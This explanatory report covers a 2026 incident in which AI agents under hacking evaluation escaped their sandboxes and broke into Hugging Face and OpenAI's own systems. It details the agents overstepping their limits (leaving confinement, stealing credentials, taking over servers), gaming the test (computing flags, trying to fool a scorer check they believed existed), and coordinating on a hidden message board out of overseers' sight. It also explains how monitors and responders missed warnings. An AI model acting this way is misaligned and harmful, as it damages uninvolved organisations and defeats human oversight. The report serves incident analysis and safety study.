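# The Associated Press timeline of AI safety incidents since the Hugging Face attack

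## What the AP timeline records and how AI agents are tested

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next eleven weeks, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI disclosed or confirmed further cases in which their AI systems had done things on other people's computers that nobody had asked for. The Associated Press (AP) gathered these cases into a timeline for newspaper readers. Barbara Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (2026) lists the newest announcement first and describes each in a few paragraphs.

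### The editions and their entries

AP revised the timeline as more cases came out, and newspapers ran the new versions under the same headline. Dated copies exist for September 30, October 10 and October 23, 2026. Ortutay's September 30 version has seven entries, from the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's decision on September 28 to hold back a new model. The October 10 version has nine. One of the two additions covers Anthropic's disclosure on October 9 that one of its models had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website.

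The other addition, which was not in the September 30 edition, concerns suspected AI activity on a Canadian government website. The timeline lists it under September 28, the day Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported the activity to the Canadian government. A date in the timeline can therefore mark a report to a government as well as a company's public statement.

The Winnipeg Free Press, a Canadian daily, carried all three editions of Ortutay's piece. The September version was 1,271 words long and the October 10 version 1,611. The October 23 version had the same introduction but was down to 1,343 words. The nine entries in the October 10 edition, the longest, appear below with the oldest announcement first. The dates of the attack on Hugging Face's systems come from the company's own technical timeline, and the April date comes from ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI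 models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The other dates are AP's, and a dash marks an event that AP does not date.

| Announced (2026) | Event (2026) | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21 | July 9–13 | OpenAI | Models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 30 | From April | Anthropic | Models broke into three outside organizations during hacking tests |
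| August 5 | – | Meta | A model reached the internet during a hacking test and broke into another company |
| September 18 | May | Google | A Gemini model broke into three companies during a hacking test |
| September 24 | June 18 | OpenAI | An agent got into an Australian portal for Medicare statistics |
| September 25 | – | OpenAI | Agents used US financial-regulator and census websites in unexpected ways |
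| September 28 | May 28 and June 9 | Unconfirmed | Agents tried and apparently failed to hack Library and Archives Canada |
| September 28 | September 28 | OpenAI | The company delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns |
| October 9 | July 18 | Anthropic | A model sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website |

The word "since" in AP's headline refers to when the incidents were announced. Many of them happened before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's first incidents date from April, Google's from May, the Canadian attempts from May and June, and the Australian breach from June. The false tip in Philadelphia came a few days after the attack and three days before OpenAI's statement. Every dated incident in the table had begun before July 21. The only later date is for OpenAI's decision to delay the release of a model, which is not an incident.

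The timeline's entries cluster between July and October partly because companies searched for incidents. Anthropic searched its test records in response to the OpenAI case, ABC News reported. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in new model misbehavior disclosure* (Huamani and Burke, AP, 2026) reports that OpenAI found its agents' visits to those websites during its own review. Other cases came to light because of people outside the companies. Google disclosed its three break-ins after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal, Australia's prime minister made the Medicare breach public, and Transluce found the Canadian attempts. The cluster therefore reflects when incidents were disclosed, and is not evidence that agents misbehaved more often after July than before.

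The nine entries are also a selection, which Ortutay describes as "some notable events". On September 26 the news site Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. The true figure depends on what is counted as an incident. OpenAI told Huamani and Burke that notifying an organization of unexpected model behavior does not mean that a security incident took place.

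### AP's two readings

Ortutay writes that the incidents all involve AI systems that "appeared to" evade human instructions, leaving open whether they did. She reports two interpretations without choosing between them. Industry critics blame the companies, arguing that many of the worst cases, including the hacks of outside websites, resulted from lapses in the companies' own security. Others focus on what the agents turned out to be capable of, and fear that such systems could break away and pursue their own agenda.

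The second fear is much older than the timeline. PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026) reports that by September, warnings from inside the industry had revived a long-running debate over whether advanced AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's survival. The readings are compatible. The experts quoted in Booth's TIME article *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) found gaps in OpenAI's security and monitoring and also in alignment, or how well a model's behavior matches what people want from it.

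The interpretation that fits each case depends a good deal on what the agent was supposed to be doing. In the four earliest announcements, the agent was taking a hacking test.

### Agents and why companies test them

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to complete a task over many steps. The model produces only text. A program around it carries out any command in that text, such as opening a page or running code, and passes the result back to the model, which then writes its next command. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or steps. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and often no person looks at any of them while it is working.

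Most people will meet agents as a consumer product. The Altoona Mirror's *How to best use your new AI agent* (2026) describes a surging market in which Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and others offer agents that work proactively on tasks for users, such as shopping. Because these tools are general, an agent that can complete a checkout form can also complete a police tip form, and one that can write and run code has much of what it needs to attack a server.

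This is why companies evaluate their models' hacking ability. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and companies often run one before release so that they know how well the model can hack. Joshua Saxe, co-founder of the cybersecurity firm Abundant Security, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that within six months AI had become powerful enough to automate hacking, and that it would only get better and cheaper.

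These results have affected model development. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model called Astra because of concerns about its hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that this may be the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically for that reason. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that in June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model from public release on cybersecurity grounds. Two weeks later, the two sides reached an agreement that let the model return.

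The timeline shows that testing is risky, but stopping is risky too. Anthropic said publicly after its July disclosure that it had halted tests of its AI on cybersecurity problems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The halt rules out another break-in during such a test, but it also leaves the company knowing less about what a criminal could do with its next model.

### How a hacking test works

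Testers can't let an agent practice on strangers' computers, so they use a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep the agent's actions away from other systems and the internet. It typically consists of virtual machines, which are computers that exist only as software on a larger machine. They can exchange data with one another but should have no route to the outside. The agent can break anything in the sandbox, and the testers delete the machines afterwards. Scientific American calls this arrangement confinement.

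The isolation depends on settings, which people sometimes get wrong. An opening to the internet may go unnoticed for a long time because the test otherwise runs as it should. Ortutay reports that Meta attributed its own case to a "misconfiguration" of this kind.

A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Ortutay writes that in Anthropic's tests, the models received a fictional scenario and were told that the flag was on another machine on the network, which they had to break into to retrieve it.

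Suppose testers build a sandbox with two virtual machines. The agent works from one, and the other simulates the server of a made-up firm, Larkfield Bakery. The testers deliberately give this server a weakness, such as an easily guessed password. One file on the server contains the flag, which is the text "blue heron 4471". The testers tell the agent that Larkfield Bakery wants its security checked, and instruct it to find the flag on the bakery's server and submit it. A scorer, the automated program that decides whether an agent has passed, then compares the answer with a stored copy of the flag and gives one point for a match or zero for anything else. Testers run many such tasks, some much harder, and measure the agent's ability by the share of flags it finds.

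With a flag, a program can grade thousands of attempts without a human judge, and there is no dispute over whether an answer is correct. But the scorer in the example checks only the three words submitted, not how the agent got them.

The public version of a model might well refuse the bakery task, because companies train their models to refuse requests for attacks and add filters and monitors to catch what gets through. These protections are imprecise, and Anthropic acknowledged that a new one on Fable would reject some "benign requests", according to Michigan Public. If they stay on during a test, a score of zero could mean either that the model cannot hack or that a filter stopped it from trying. Testers want to measure the ability itself, since a determined attacker may find a way past the filter.

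OpenAI and Anthropic therefore remove some guardrails when they test hacking ability, Michigan Public reports. This makes the measurement more accurate, but it also means that the model most likely to attack is the one inside the sandbox, and the sandbox is the main barrier between it and everyone else. OpenAI's models had reduced guardrails before the Hugging Face attack because they were supposed to be in an isolated environment, Ortutay writes.

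### Reward hacking and misalignment

If the testers of the bakery task accidentally leave the scorer's copy of the flag in a folder the agent can read, the agent can copy out "blue heron 4471", submit it and get its point without touching the bakery's server. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend. Despite its name, reward hacking need not involve breaking into anything, and a model that games a spelling test is doing it too.

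The behavior comes from training. Fortune (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a method in which models learn by trial and error to maximize a reward, and notes that they may learn to obtain it by cheating on an assessment or through harmful actions. In outline, the model attempts a task many times, and training makes the steps that earned a point more likely in future and those that earned zero less likely. It reinforces a successful route even if the route was unfair, unless someone has built a check for that into the scorer.

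If one attempt in five hundred finds the stored flag, it earns the same full marks as an honest solution, and the model becomes slightly more likely to search its surroundings for answers. With enough repetition, this can become a habit, which may then show up in an evaluation, even though no training or reward is involved. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both pointed to their reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks and their scorers) as a source of the problem. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* gives a similar explanation for the Hugging Face case, saying that the models escaped containment in an attempt to cheat.

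Another kind of failure can occur if the sandbox is mistakenly left connected to the internet, even if the agent can't reach the scorer's copy of the flag. If a real bakery has a name similar to the practice one, the agent might find the real bakery's server and break into it in search of the flag. The agent may not have been cheating, since it may have mistaken the real server for the practice target. But the damage is worse than in the first case, because it falls on a business that never agreed to take part.

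Misalignment, which includes reward hacking, means that a model acts against what its developers or users intend. Huamani and Burke explain OpenAI's phrase "misaligned model activity" more loosely, as AI systems behaving in undesired ways. OpenAI's review of such activity included agents that had only read public data on government websites. Misalignment does not require malice. Philip Torr, a professor of engineering science at Oxford, told Scientific American that the Hugging Face attack showed the problem of misspecified goals. In his view, the model "wasn't malicious" and did what its training had optimized it to do.

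The fear that agents might pursue their own agenda is a much stronger claim, because such agents would need aims that they keep from one task to the next and would follow even against their developers. An agent that copies a flag from the wrong folder is weak evidence of this because it is still trying to finish its assigned task, though by illegitimate means.

The agent that attacked the real bakery is harder to classify, but its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, can help. If the agent wrote that the server seemed to be part of the exercise, the fault lies mostly with whoever left the connection open. If it wrote that the server looked like a real company's and attacked it anyway, better settings would have prevented the harm, but the model's behavior would still need explaining.

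## The attack on Hugging Face, May to July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a problem that had been building in OpenAI's research systems since the spring. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Staff saw signs of this in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, before any agent had broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's technical report of August 26, 2026 is the fullest record. Hugging Face gave its own account in *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (July 27, 2026).

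### Notes on a package server

Most programs rely on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, so agents that write programs often have to install them. To keep its sandboxes from downloading packages directly from the public internet, OpenAI ran a package server, a machine inside its research network that fetched packages and passed them on. The server ran Artifactory, a product of the company JFrog. Agents without internet access could still use this server, which could reach the internet. Many agents also shared one login, so they could read files that other agents had written to the server.

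On May 8, during an ordinary training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. After working for a long time, the agent tried to make the package server fetch the files, though its instructions did not call for hacking. The attempt failed, but in the process the agent wrote a file to the server.

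Four days later another agent, missing a protein database file, left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From May 13 other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became what OpenAI calls a message board. The agents did not need to exploit a security flaw, because their normal login let them write files.

By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in the package server to reach the internet, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and also saw internet access that the rules did not allow.

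On May 13, one of the agents allowed to browse the web through a filtered service searched Hugging Face for the missing protein file. A Hugging Face user had left an access token, which works like a password, exposed in public, and the agent used it. On May 26, agents found six such tokens. They used them to create a repository (a storage area for code or data) on the site and to set up a small application there that relayed their web requests. OpenAI writes that it has no evidence connecting this activity to the July attack.

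CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported on September 16 that, according to outside researchers who had reviewed the activity, agents hijacked user accounts and tested Hugging Face's site itself for vulnerabilities as early as May. The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) adds that the agents used two accounts to send malformed files to the site's servers. OpenAI's description of May covers the exposed tokens and the relay but not the malformed files. If the researchers are right, agents were looking for weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems well before July, even if the July agents knew nothing about it.

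### An alert, an outage and a restart

On June 11, OpenAI began training another experimental model, designed to be highly persistent, according to a timeline that the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, compiled from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. This was OpenAI's internal research model, which later drove most of the attack. The model had access to the same package server, which still held the earlier agents' notes.

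On June 26, agents went much further than their predecessors while taking ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software weakness to capture a flag. The agents used a previously unknown flaw in the package server to give their shared login administrator rights. They then created their own administrator accounts, and within three days they were running their own code on the server.

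On June 27, a security monitoring tool raised an alert because something in the research network was systematically scanning other machines. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run.

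The agents continued for another week, until the package server failed under the volume of their activity late on July 4. Responders investigating the outage the next day found an account and software additions that nobody at OpenAI had authorized, and concluded that someone or something had gained administrator control. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

By July 6 OpenAI had a rebuilt server running. It had removed the shared login from new research work, blocked the flaw that gave the agents administrator access, and reported that flaw to JFrog. OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which accompanies its technical report, explains that the rebuild also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before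 Hugging Face* (2026), and resumed hacking evaluations on July 7.

The repair fixed the vulnerability that responders had found, but agents without internet access could still send requests to a server that had it, which was what had made the vulnerability useful. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on July 6. Another attempt succeeded just after midnight on July 8 (all times are in Coordinated Universal Time).

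### July 8 to 13

The first outside page the agents reached was a public list of software bugs. Later that day they used a different method to set up a new message board on the package server, and some began using it to ask for public material from Hugging Face repositories about their tests. They had worked out that the site might host datasets and solutions for ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

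These agents ran on the internal research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. Both models had the reduced safeguards usual in hacking tests.

On July 9 two agents independently took full control of the virtual machine beneath their sandboxes. One then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but it got around them through further weaknesses in the package server. The same day, an agent looking for ExploitGym solutions found an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. The application ran CyberGym, a related hacking benchmark. The agent found no answers there, but it gained control of the customer's container, the isolated environment in which the application ran. The container became the base for what followed.

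On July 10, an agent found 14 more Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset on the site. The tokens could be used to upload files as well as read them. The agent checked that they worked, then posted them on the message board for the other agents.

Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets on machines called workers. Early on July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset containing a file that made a worker expose its confidential settings, including credentials for Hugging Face's live systems. Less than half an hour later, those credentials were on the message board. At 16:07 that day, an agent used another previously unknown flaw in the dataset processing to run its own command on a worker.

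From there, the agents gained administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together, in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the machines behind its live service. They took full control of at least one underlying machine and gained access equivalent to an administrator's in one cluster. In another cluster, they created a process with access to its host machine.

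During the night of July 12 to 13, the agents used stolen credentials to connect the Modal customer's container to Hugging Face's private network. They downloaded four private code repositories through this connection. They also altered a private repository and opened a draft request to merge the change into the company's code. This caused Hugging Face's automated testing system to run some of the agents' code, but the change never reached the live service. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13.

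### What the agents took and what they left alone

Hugging Face's first statement reported no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site. The company had also checked the software it distributes and found it clean, but it was still working out whether the attack had affected customers' data. By July 27 it had found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The agents had also read some technical records of search queries, but no other customer records. The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduces these findings in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

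The figure of five datasets covers only customer content. The agents also took source code, dozens of keys to other companies' services, and credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, internal messaging system and private network. An attacker could have used these to do serious damage to the site or spy on its users. OpenAI's report says the agents downloaded one private benchmark file of 731 megabytes from a user's account. In a few cases, agents also copied private data into public datasets on Hugging Face, at least once in encrypted form.

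Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical timeline, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune (2026) reports. He pointed out that it issued every destructive command to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. This is good evidence that the agents did not set out to damage anything. But they were less careful elsewhere, altering a private repository and starting new processes on Hugging Face's machines.

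Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing many others as a precaution. It hired outside investigators, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their own access tokens. Neither company has put a figure on the cost.

### Other companies' accounts and services

In a July 28 update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had used credentials already exposed on the internet to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack. The agents used one account to relay traffic and prepare files, and another to store data. They only read from the remaining two. In its technical report, OpenAI calls one of these services "Organization 1". The agents used a customer's account there to hold stolen credentials and attack files from July 9 to 13, and OpenAI found no sign of harm to the service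 beyond that account.

Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that a customer had published an entry point that let anyone run code in the customer's sandboxes (quoted in Willison, 2026). Bubna said the agent had used it but had not compromised Modal's own platform. The agents also used public web tools, such as sites for sharing text and taking screenshots of web pages, without breaking into them.

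JFrog's part was different because the flaws were in its product. OpenAI told the company about the flaws its agents had found and others that turned up in the later review. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for a new version of Artifactory listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff. The fixes also benefit every other company that runs the software.

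### The attack inside OpenAI

While some agents were attacking Hugging Face, others attacked OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI treats this as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. Starting on July 9, an agent tried to replace a trusted piece of test software on the package server with its own version, so that the target it was supposed to hack would run the agent's code. The swap worked, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine then ran the false version.

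On July 13 agents took over the package server a second time through another unknown flaw. They stole the cryptographic key the server uses to sign login credentials, which let them make administrator credentials for themselves. Some of this material stayed on the server. Six days later agents in a separate test found it and used it to make new credentials without having to repeat the break-in. These later agents ran on a different internal model, one from the same family as OpenAI's upcoming Astra.

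The most serious breach of OpenAI's own systems happened on July 19, when agents used a recently published flaw in the operating system to take control of one of the company's machines and then spread through the surrounding research systems. They gained administrator access to a cluster and read 956 entries from a store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. They also created public connections that may have exposed a small part of the research infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

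The monitoring tool had raised an alert at 12:03 that day. The agents read the store of passwords at 14:43 and took control of the machine at 15:59. At 17:34 an agent captured its flag by solving the challenge as the designers had intended. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert, and much of the damage inside OpenAI happened in that time.

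### How Hugging Face detected and reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face detected the intruders with a language model that separates real warnings from everyday noise in its security data. Several signals together pointed to a break-in. The agents had entered the live systems early on a Saturday. Hugging Face later announced improvements, including an alert that reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend may have slowed its response.

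While driving the agents out, the company's staff recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside machine used as a base for the attack. They matched these with Hugging Face's own records and reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune. The number of actions varied unevenly from day to day, according to counts that noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* takes from the July 27 report.

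| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up outside control |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Exploring possible targets |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's clusters and network |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

These add up to 17,613. The total counts only what investigators could recover, so the real number is probably higher.

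Reading so many entries by hand would have taken days, so Hugging Face wanted AI models to do it. It first tried leading commercial models that run on their makers' servers. The investigators had to submit large quantities of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The model did the analysis in hours on the company's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

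When Hugging Face described this on July 16, it did not know what had attacked it. It guessed that the attacker was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model without any. The attackers were in fact a commercial company's models with their filters deliberately switched off. Meanwhile, the filters on commercial models were slowing the defenders. Willison thought this made a strong case that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. Hugging Face was more cautious. It wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models' security abilities.

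### Two investigations meet on July 20

OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's announcement. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed any of OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the attack with the company's own tests.

The July 19 alert did not reveal the connection either, because it concerned unusual use of credentials on OpenAI's own network. Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. They also examined the account at Organization 1, where the agents by then seemed to have been storing material for their attacks, and found Hugging Face credentials among its files. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled.

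Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. The two companies had been investigating opposite ends of the same attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* cites a Reuters report that the attacker went unidentified for about a week, which fits the seven days between the end of the attack and this exchange.

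OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models," its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on social media (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). In its statement, the company credited its own security team with discovering the activity internally and Hugging Face with detecting and stopping it on Hugging Face's systems. Both claims are accurate, but Hugging Face had cut the agents off six days before OpenAI's alert. OpenAI's staff had noticed an attack on OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had left those systems alone after July 13, the company might have taken longer to learn what they had done elsewhere.

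The July 21 statement also described the more powerful of the two models as "pre-release", which suggested that it would be released. OpenAI corrected this a week later, saying the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release.

### How long the attack lasted

Journalists have reported that the attack lasted two and a half days, four and a half days or two months, depending on which event they count from.

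The agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for about two and a half days, from early on July 11 until July 13. The whole campaign, as far as Hugging Face could recover it, lasted about four and a half days. It began with the first logged action at 02:28 on July 9, when the agents were still taking over the outside machine, and ended at 14:14 on July 13. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, by Dubach, describes how Hugging Face at first worded this timeline badly and later corrected it.

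The "two months" figure comes from reports in September that agents had probed the site in May. The first known misuse of a Hugging Face account was on May 13, when an agent used an exposed token, 59 days before the main attack, the break-in on July 11. Nobody has shown that agents had access to the company's internal systems between those dates.

The agent was in Hugging Face's system for about two and a half days, and that time was part of the attack. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* instead reported that the agent had been there that long before carrying out more than 17,600 hacking actions, which would mean Hugging Face had missed a waiting intruder.

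Dubach, following Hugging Face, puts the first command with full control of the outside machine at 04:01 on July 9, whereas OpenAI puts the first confirmed control of the Modal customer's container at 11:34. Each company was working from incomplete logs, and the difference does not affect the overall length of the attack.

### The missed warnings

OpenAI had three opportunities to act before its agents reached Hugging Face's servers. The first came in late May and was in some ways the most informative, because the team saw both the message board and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI published two accounts in August but did not explain in either what the team did with this knowledge.

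On June 27 the responders understood much of what was happening but let the run continue. Stopping it would not by itself have prevented the July attack, which came from tests started later. But it would have ended the agents' administrator access to the package server a week sooner, and it might have led someone to ask why agents in separate sandboxes were communicating. The internal research model was in training during those weeks and could reach the message board.

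After the outage, OpenAI investigated a third time and treated the matter as a break-in to repair. According to its technical report, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or see why communication between the agents mattered. Responders had identified the board on June 27, and another team had seen it a month earlier, but the information had not reached the people who decided to restart the tests.

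OpenAI published two documents about the incident on August 26. The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The blog post goes slightly further and says "should have". It also acknowledges that weaknesses in how the company responded to early warnings and passed them on contributed to the incident. OpenAI was still reviewing those decisions when it published the documents.

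OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehavior. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but had not switched them on for these tests. The company estimates that the version in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, so this was an easier test than the monitors would have faced in July. The estimate also assumes that responders would have stopped the agents once alerted, which they did not do on June 27.

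## Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

On August 26, 2026, OpenAI and a team of three outside researchers published separate explanations of the attack. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought, and a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

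Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were taking a hacking test that many of them could not pass honestly. The agents had a way to cheat but wrongly thought the scorer would detect it, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The evidence for their beliefs and motives is what they wrote as they worked.

### Tasks with no solution

Each ExploitGym task names a program and a particular flaw in it. The agent must use that flaw to capture the flag, and the instructions warned that any other route would count as a failure. But the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. They included these tasks unintentionally, since it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable.

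OpenAI reviewed its own results and found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22%. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700.

The creators' estimate would make about 270 to 360 tasks impossible, well above 198. OpenAI's scorer may have checked only the flag, which could explain the difference. An agent that captured the flag through some other flaw would then have been credited with solving an impossible task.

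Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to use the board, and OpenAI had given some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow. An agent that can't solve its task tends to keep working until its budget runs out, so the effect of the task's difficulty is hard to separate from the effect of running time.

The agent that started the main message board on July 8 called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It worked for hours before concluding that the program's flaw could never reveal the flag, because the program discards the output that the flaw affects. By then it had noticed that other agents were using the same package server, so it left a message there asking for ideas.

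### A check that did not exist

Within an hour, another agent suggested that they could calculate the flags from public information about the benchmark. According to Wijk and colleagues, within four hours of the board's creation the agents had a cheat that worked for every task. Any of them could then have passed by submitting a calculated flag.

They held back because they had read ExploitGym's published paper and code, which describe a second check on whether the agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI's own version of the scorer lacked this check, but the agents didn't know that. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts, find the first place where the flag appeared and fail any agent that had cheated to get it. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its calculated flag, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs.

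Their guess was wrong, but it had some basis. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* pointed out that the public code does penalize an agent that first sees the flag by an unintended route.

OpenAI calls the episode a failed "metagame", an attempt to score higher by reasoning about how a test or training process works. The agents gained nothing from it, since they already had answers that would have passed. They believed there was a check for cheating, but they kept cheating and tried to make it look honest. This took far more work and led them much further from their assigned tasks.

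Some agents tried to swap the program they had to attack for a version they could exploit through the intended flaw. Others tried to learn how the scorer ran or to interfere with it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that projects to fool the evaluation made up most of the board's activity between the evening of July 9 and the start of the Hugging Face attack.

### How the agents worked together

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them had used the board by the end of July 13. About half of the entries that Wijk and colleagues could classify shared information or ideas, and a quarter were questions or requests. Only about 5% were for coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait.

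On July 9 a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 passed on its notes, and the new agent began delegating work to others. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the new agent.

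The agents also developed rules. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or VETO to block a plan. Some created mailboxes because the main list had become too long to search. On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign messages cryptographically, which lets readers check that messages come from the same sender. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published the keys needed for these checks and sent 429 signed messages.

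The rules worked only some of the time. When a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond, one agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then uploaded a backup. The owner later thanked it. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead when none replied. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that a third agent had ignored its requests to pause.

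Some experiments could ruin the run of whichever agent tried them, so agents acting as recruiters looked for others that had little budget left or were already poisoned, and urged them to volunteer. On July 9 an agent agreed to try forcing its own environment to restart, announced the test and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

An agent called KAM1196A had promised to crash its own target so the other agents could see what happened. It tried to put this off for two hours, and another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the information would "save hundreds". KAM1196A wrote that "continuity and fairness says go" and apparently crashed the target, though Wijk and colleagues could not confirm this.

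Wijk and colleagues describe this apparent group loyalty as altruism toward peers. Part of it also has a more ordinary explanation. Many volunteers thought their own tasks were already lost, so they gave up little by helping, and OpenAI had trained the internal research model to collaborate with other agents. But some volunteers still had large budgets, and agents often shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores. Wijk and colleagues saw very little explicit trading of favors and did not notice agents benefiting from others' work without contributing.

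The cooperation clearly helped the attack on Hugging Face, because hundreds of agents could use one agent's discovery within hours. It is unclear how much the cooperation helped with the scorer. By July 13 the agents had not found a general way past the check they imagined, and some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

### From the scorer to Hugging Face

On the morning of July 9, PHASEONE10841 found a dataset on Hugging Face that recorded another AI model's attempts at CyberGym, the benchmark related to ExploitGym. The dataset's owner had to approve each request for access, so PHASEONE10841 asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. The next day, an agent called 38148c continued the search and found the exposed tokens. Early on July 11, the same agent got a Hugging Face machine to disclose confidential data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects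 to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board took part, some perhaps only briefly.

Wijk and colleagues had AI models label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
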